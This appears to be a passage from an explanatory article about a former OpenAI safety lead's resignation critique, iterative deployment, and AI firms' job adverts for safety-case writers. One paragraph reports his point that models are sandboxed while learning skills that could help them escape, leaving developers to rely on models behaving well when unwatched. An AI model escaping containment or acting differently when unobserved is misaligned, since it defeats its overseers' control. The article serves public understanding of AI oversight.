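David Robinson held a senior version of the editor's job until he resigned in October 2026. He oversaw OpenAI's safety transparency work, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a conduit between the teams that built the models and the interested public, and notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

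Robinson writes in his resignation essay, quoted by thezvi, that as far as he knows he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He could have missed a few in a large company. However, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. An employee has little to gain by conceding this, so the exchange is better evidence about OpenAI's staff than the job adverts.

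Robinson wants two changes. The first is for AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Airlines have enough redundancy that one such mistake does not cause a disaster, and he thinks AI companies do not yet have anything similar.

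His second demand is for new science before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's. He explains that developers currently keep a model in a sandbox while training it in skills that help it escape. Once they can no longer contain it, they have to rely on the model wanting to behave well when nobody is watching. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that making models want this is a science problem and that "we don't know how".

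His two demands address separate questions that people often treat as one. He agrees with Feakins and colleagues that much of the expertise needed for present systems exists and that AI companies have failed to use it. He is closer to Westover on more capable systems, because engineering experience cannot supply a scientific result that nobody has. A company could meet his first demand by hiring, but the second also depends on scientific discoveries.

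He also criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thinks it worked well for chatbots but, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, no longer suits systems this powerful. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the practice as a "massive success", arguing that if further scaling is too dangerous, people will have learned that through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regrets helping to popularise the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from releases what they can't learn any other way, but objects when they release a model with flaws they already know about, because that speeds up the release without teaching them anything.

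OpenAI told Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done so several times in the preceding months. Most of those pauses came after something had gone wrong, so OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict Robinson's complaint.

### A new profession or a fixed conclusion

The adverts can be taken as a sign of real demand. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic as putting money behind its belief that AI is dangerous. A company that wanted only reassuring prose would hardly need to offer a safety-case specialist at least $320,000 a year or have that person appear before its board.

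Hiring can also help to create a method, because professions often form before anyone has worked out how to do the job well. Anthropic's coordinators have to improve the templates and checklists after each report for use in the next one. North Sea oil companies also learned by writing safety cases, but they had a regulator that could reject their work, whereas Anthropic's writers get detailed criticism from METR and can choose whether to act on it.

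Critics who think nobody knows how to make the risk acceptable can find support in the wording of Anthropic's job adverts. The company wanted its specialist to "demonstrate the effectiveness of our safety measures". In 2024 it advertised for a risk manager to give executives, the board and outsiders "high confidence" that it was effectively mitigating catastrophic risks. According to its advert for a coordinator, its risk reports explain why a model is safe to deploy. An applicant could fairly infer that Anthropic already knows what conclusion the work should reach.

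However, such wording is weak evidence. A safety case is by definition an argument that something is safe, so an advert for a lift engineer might read similarly. Anthropic also wants its specialist to identify gaps in the safeguards, and OpenAI wants its editor to highlight caveats. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI wants "tasteful and strategic" researchers, and suggests that they may need to report dangers without causing panic or being sidelined. But machine-learning researchers often use "taste" to mean good judgement about which problems to work on.

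A more important question is what happens when a writer can't support the conclusion. A lift engineer who finds that the brake is too weak can ask for a stronger one, and the lift stays closed until it is fitted. None of the four main adverts describes anything equivalent for a model. Anthropic's coordinator may have to choose between two duties, pushing back on bad arguments and meeting the report's deadline, because pushing back takes time.

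Robinson's experience suggests that a writer can be candid without affecting the decision to release a model. He was the lead writer of the Astra system card, which thezvi considers full of warnings for anyone who reads it carefully. OpenAI released the model despite the problems the card described. Robinson has publicly criticized the company for haste, overconfidence and lack of outside expertise, but not for having managers dictate the reports' conclusions.
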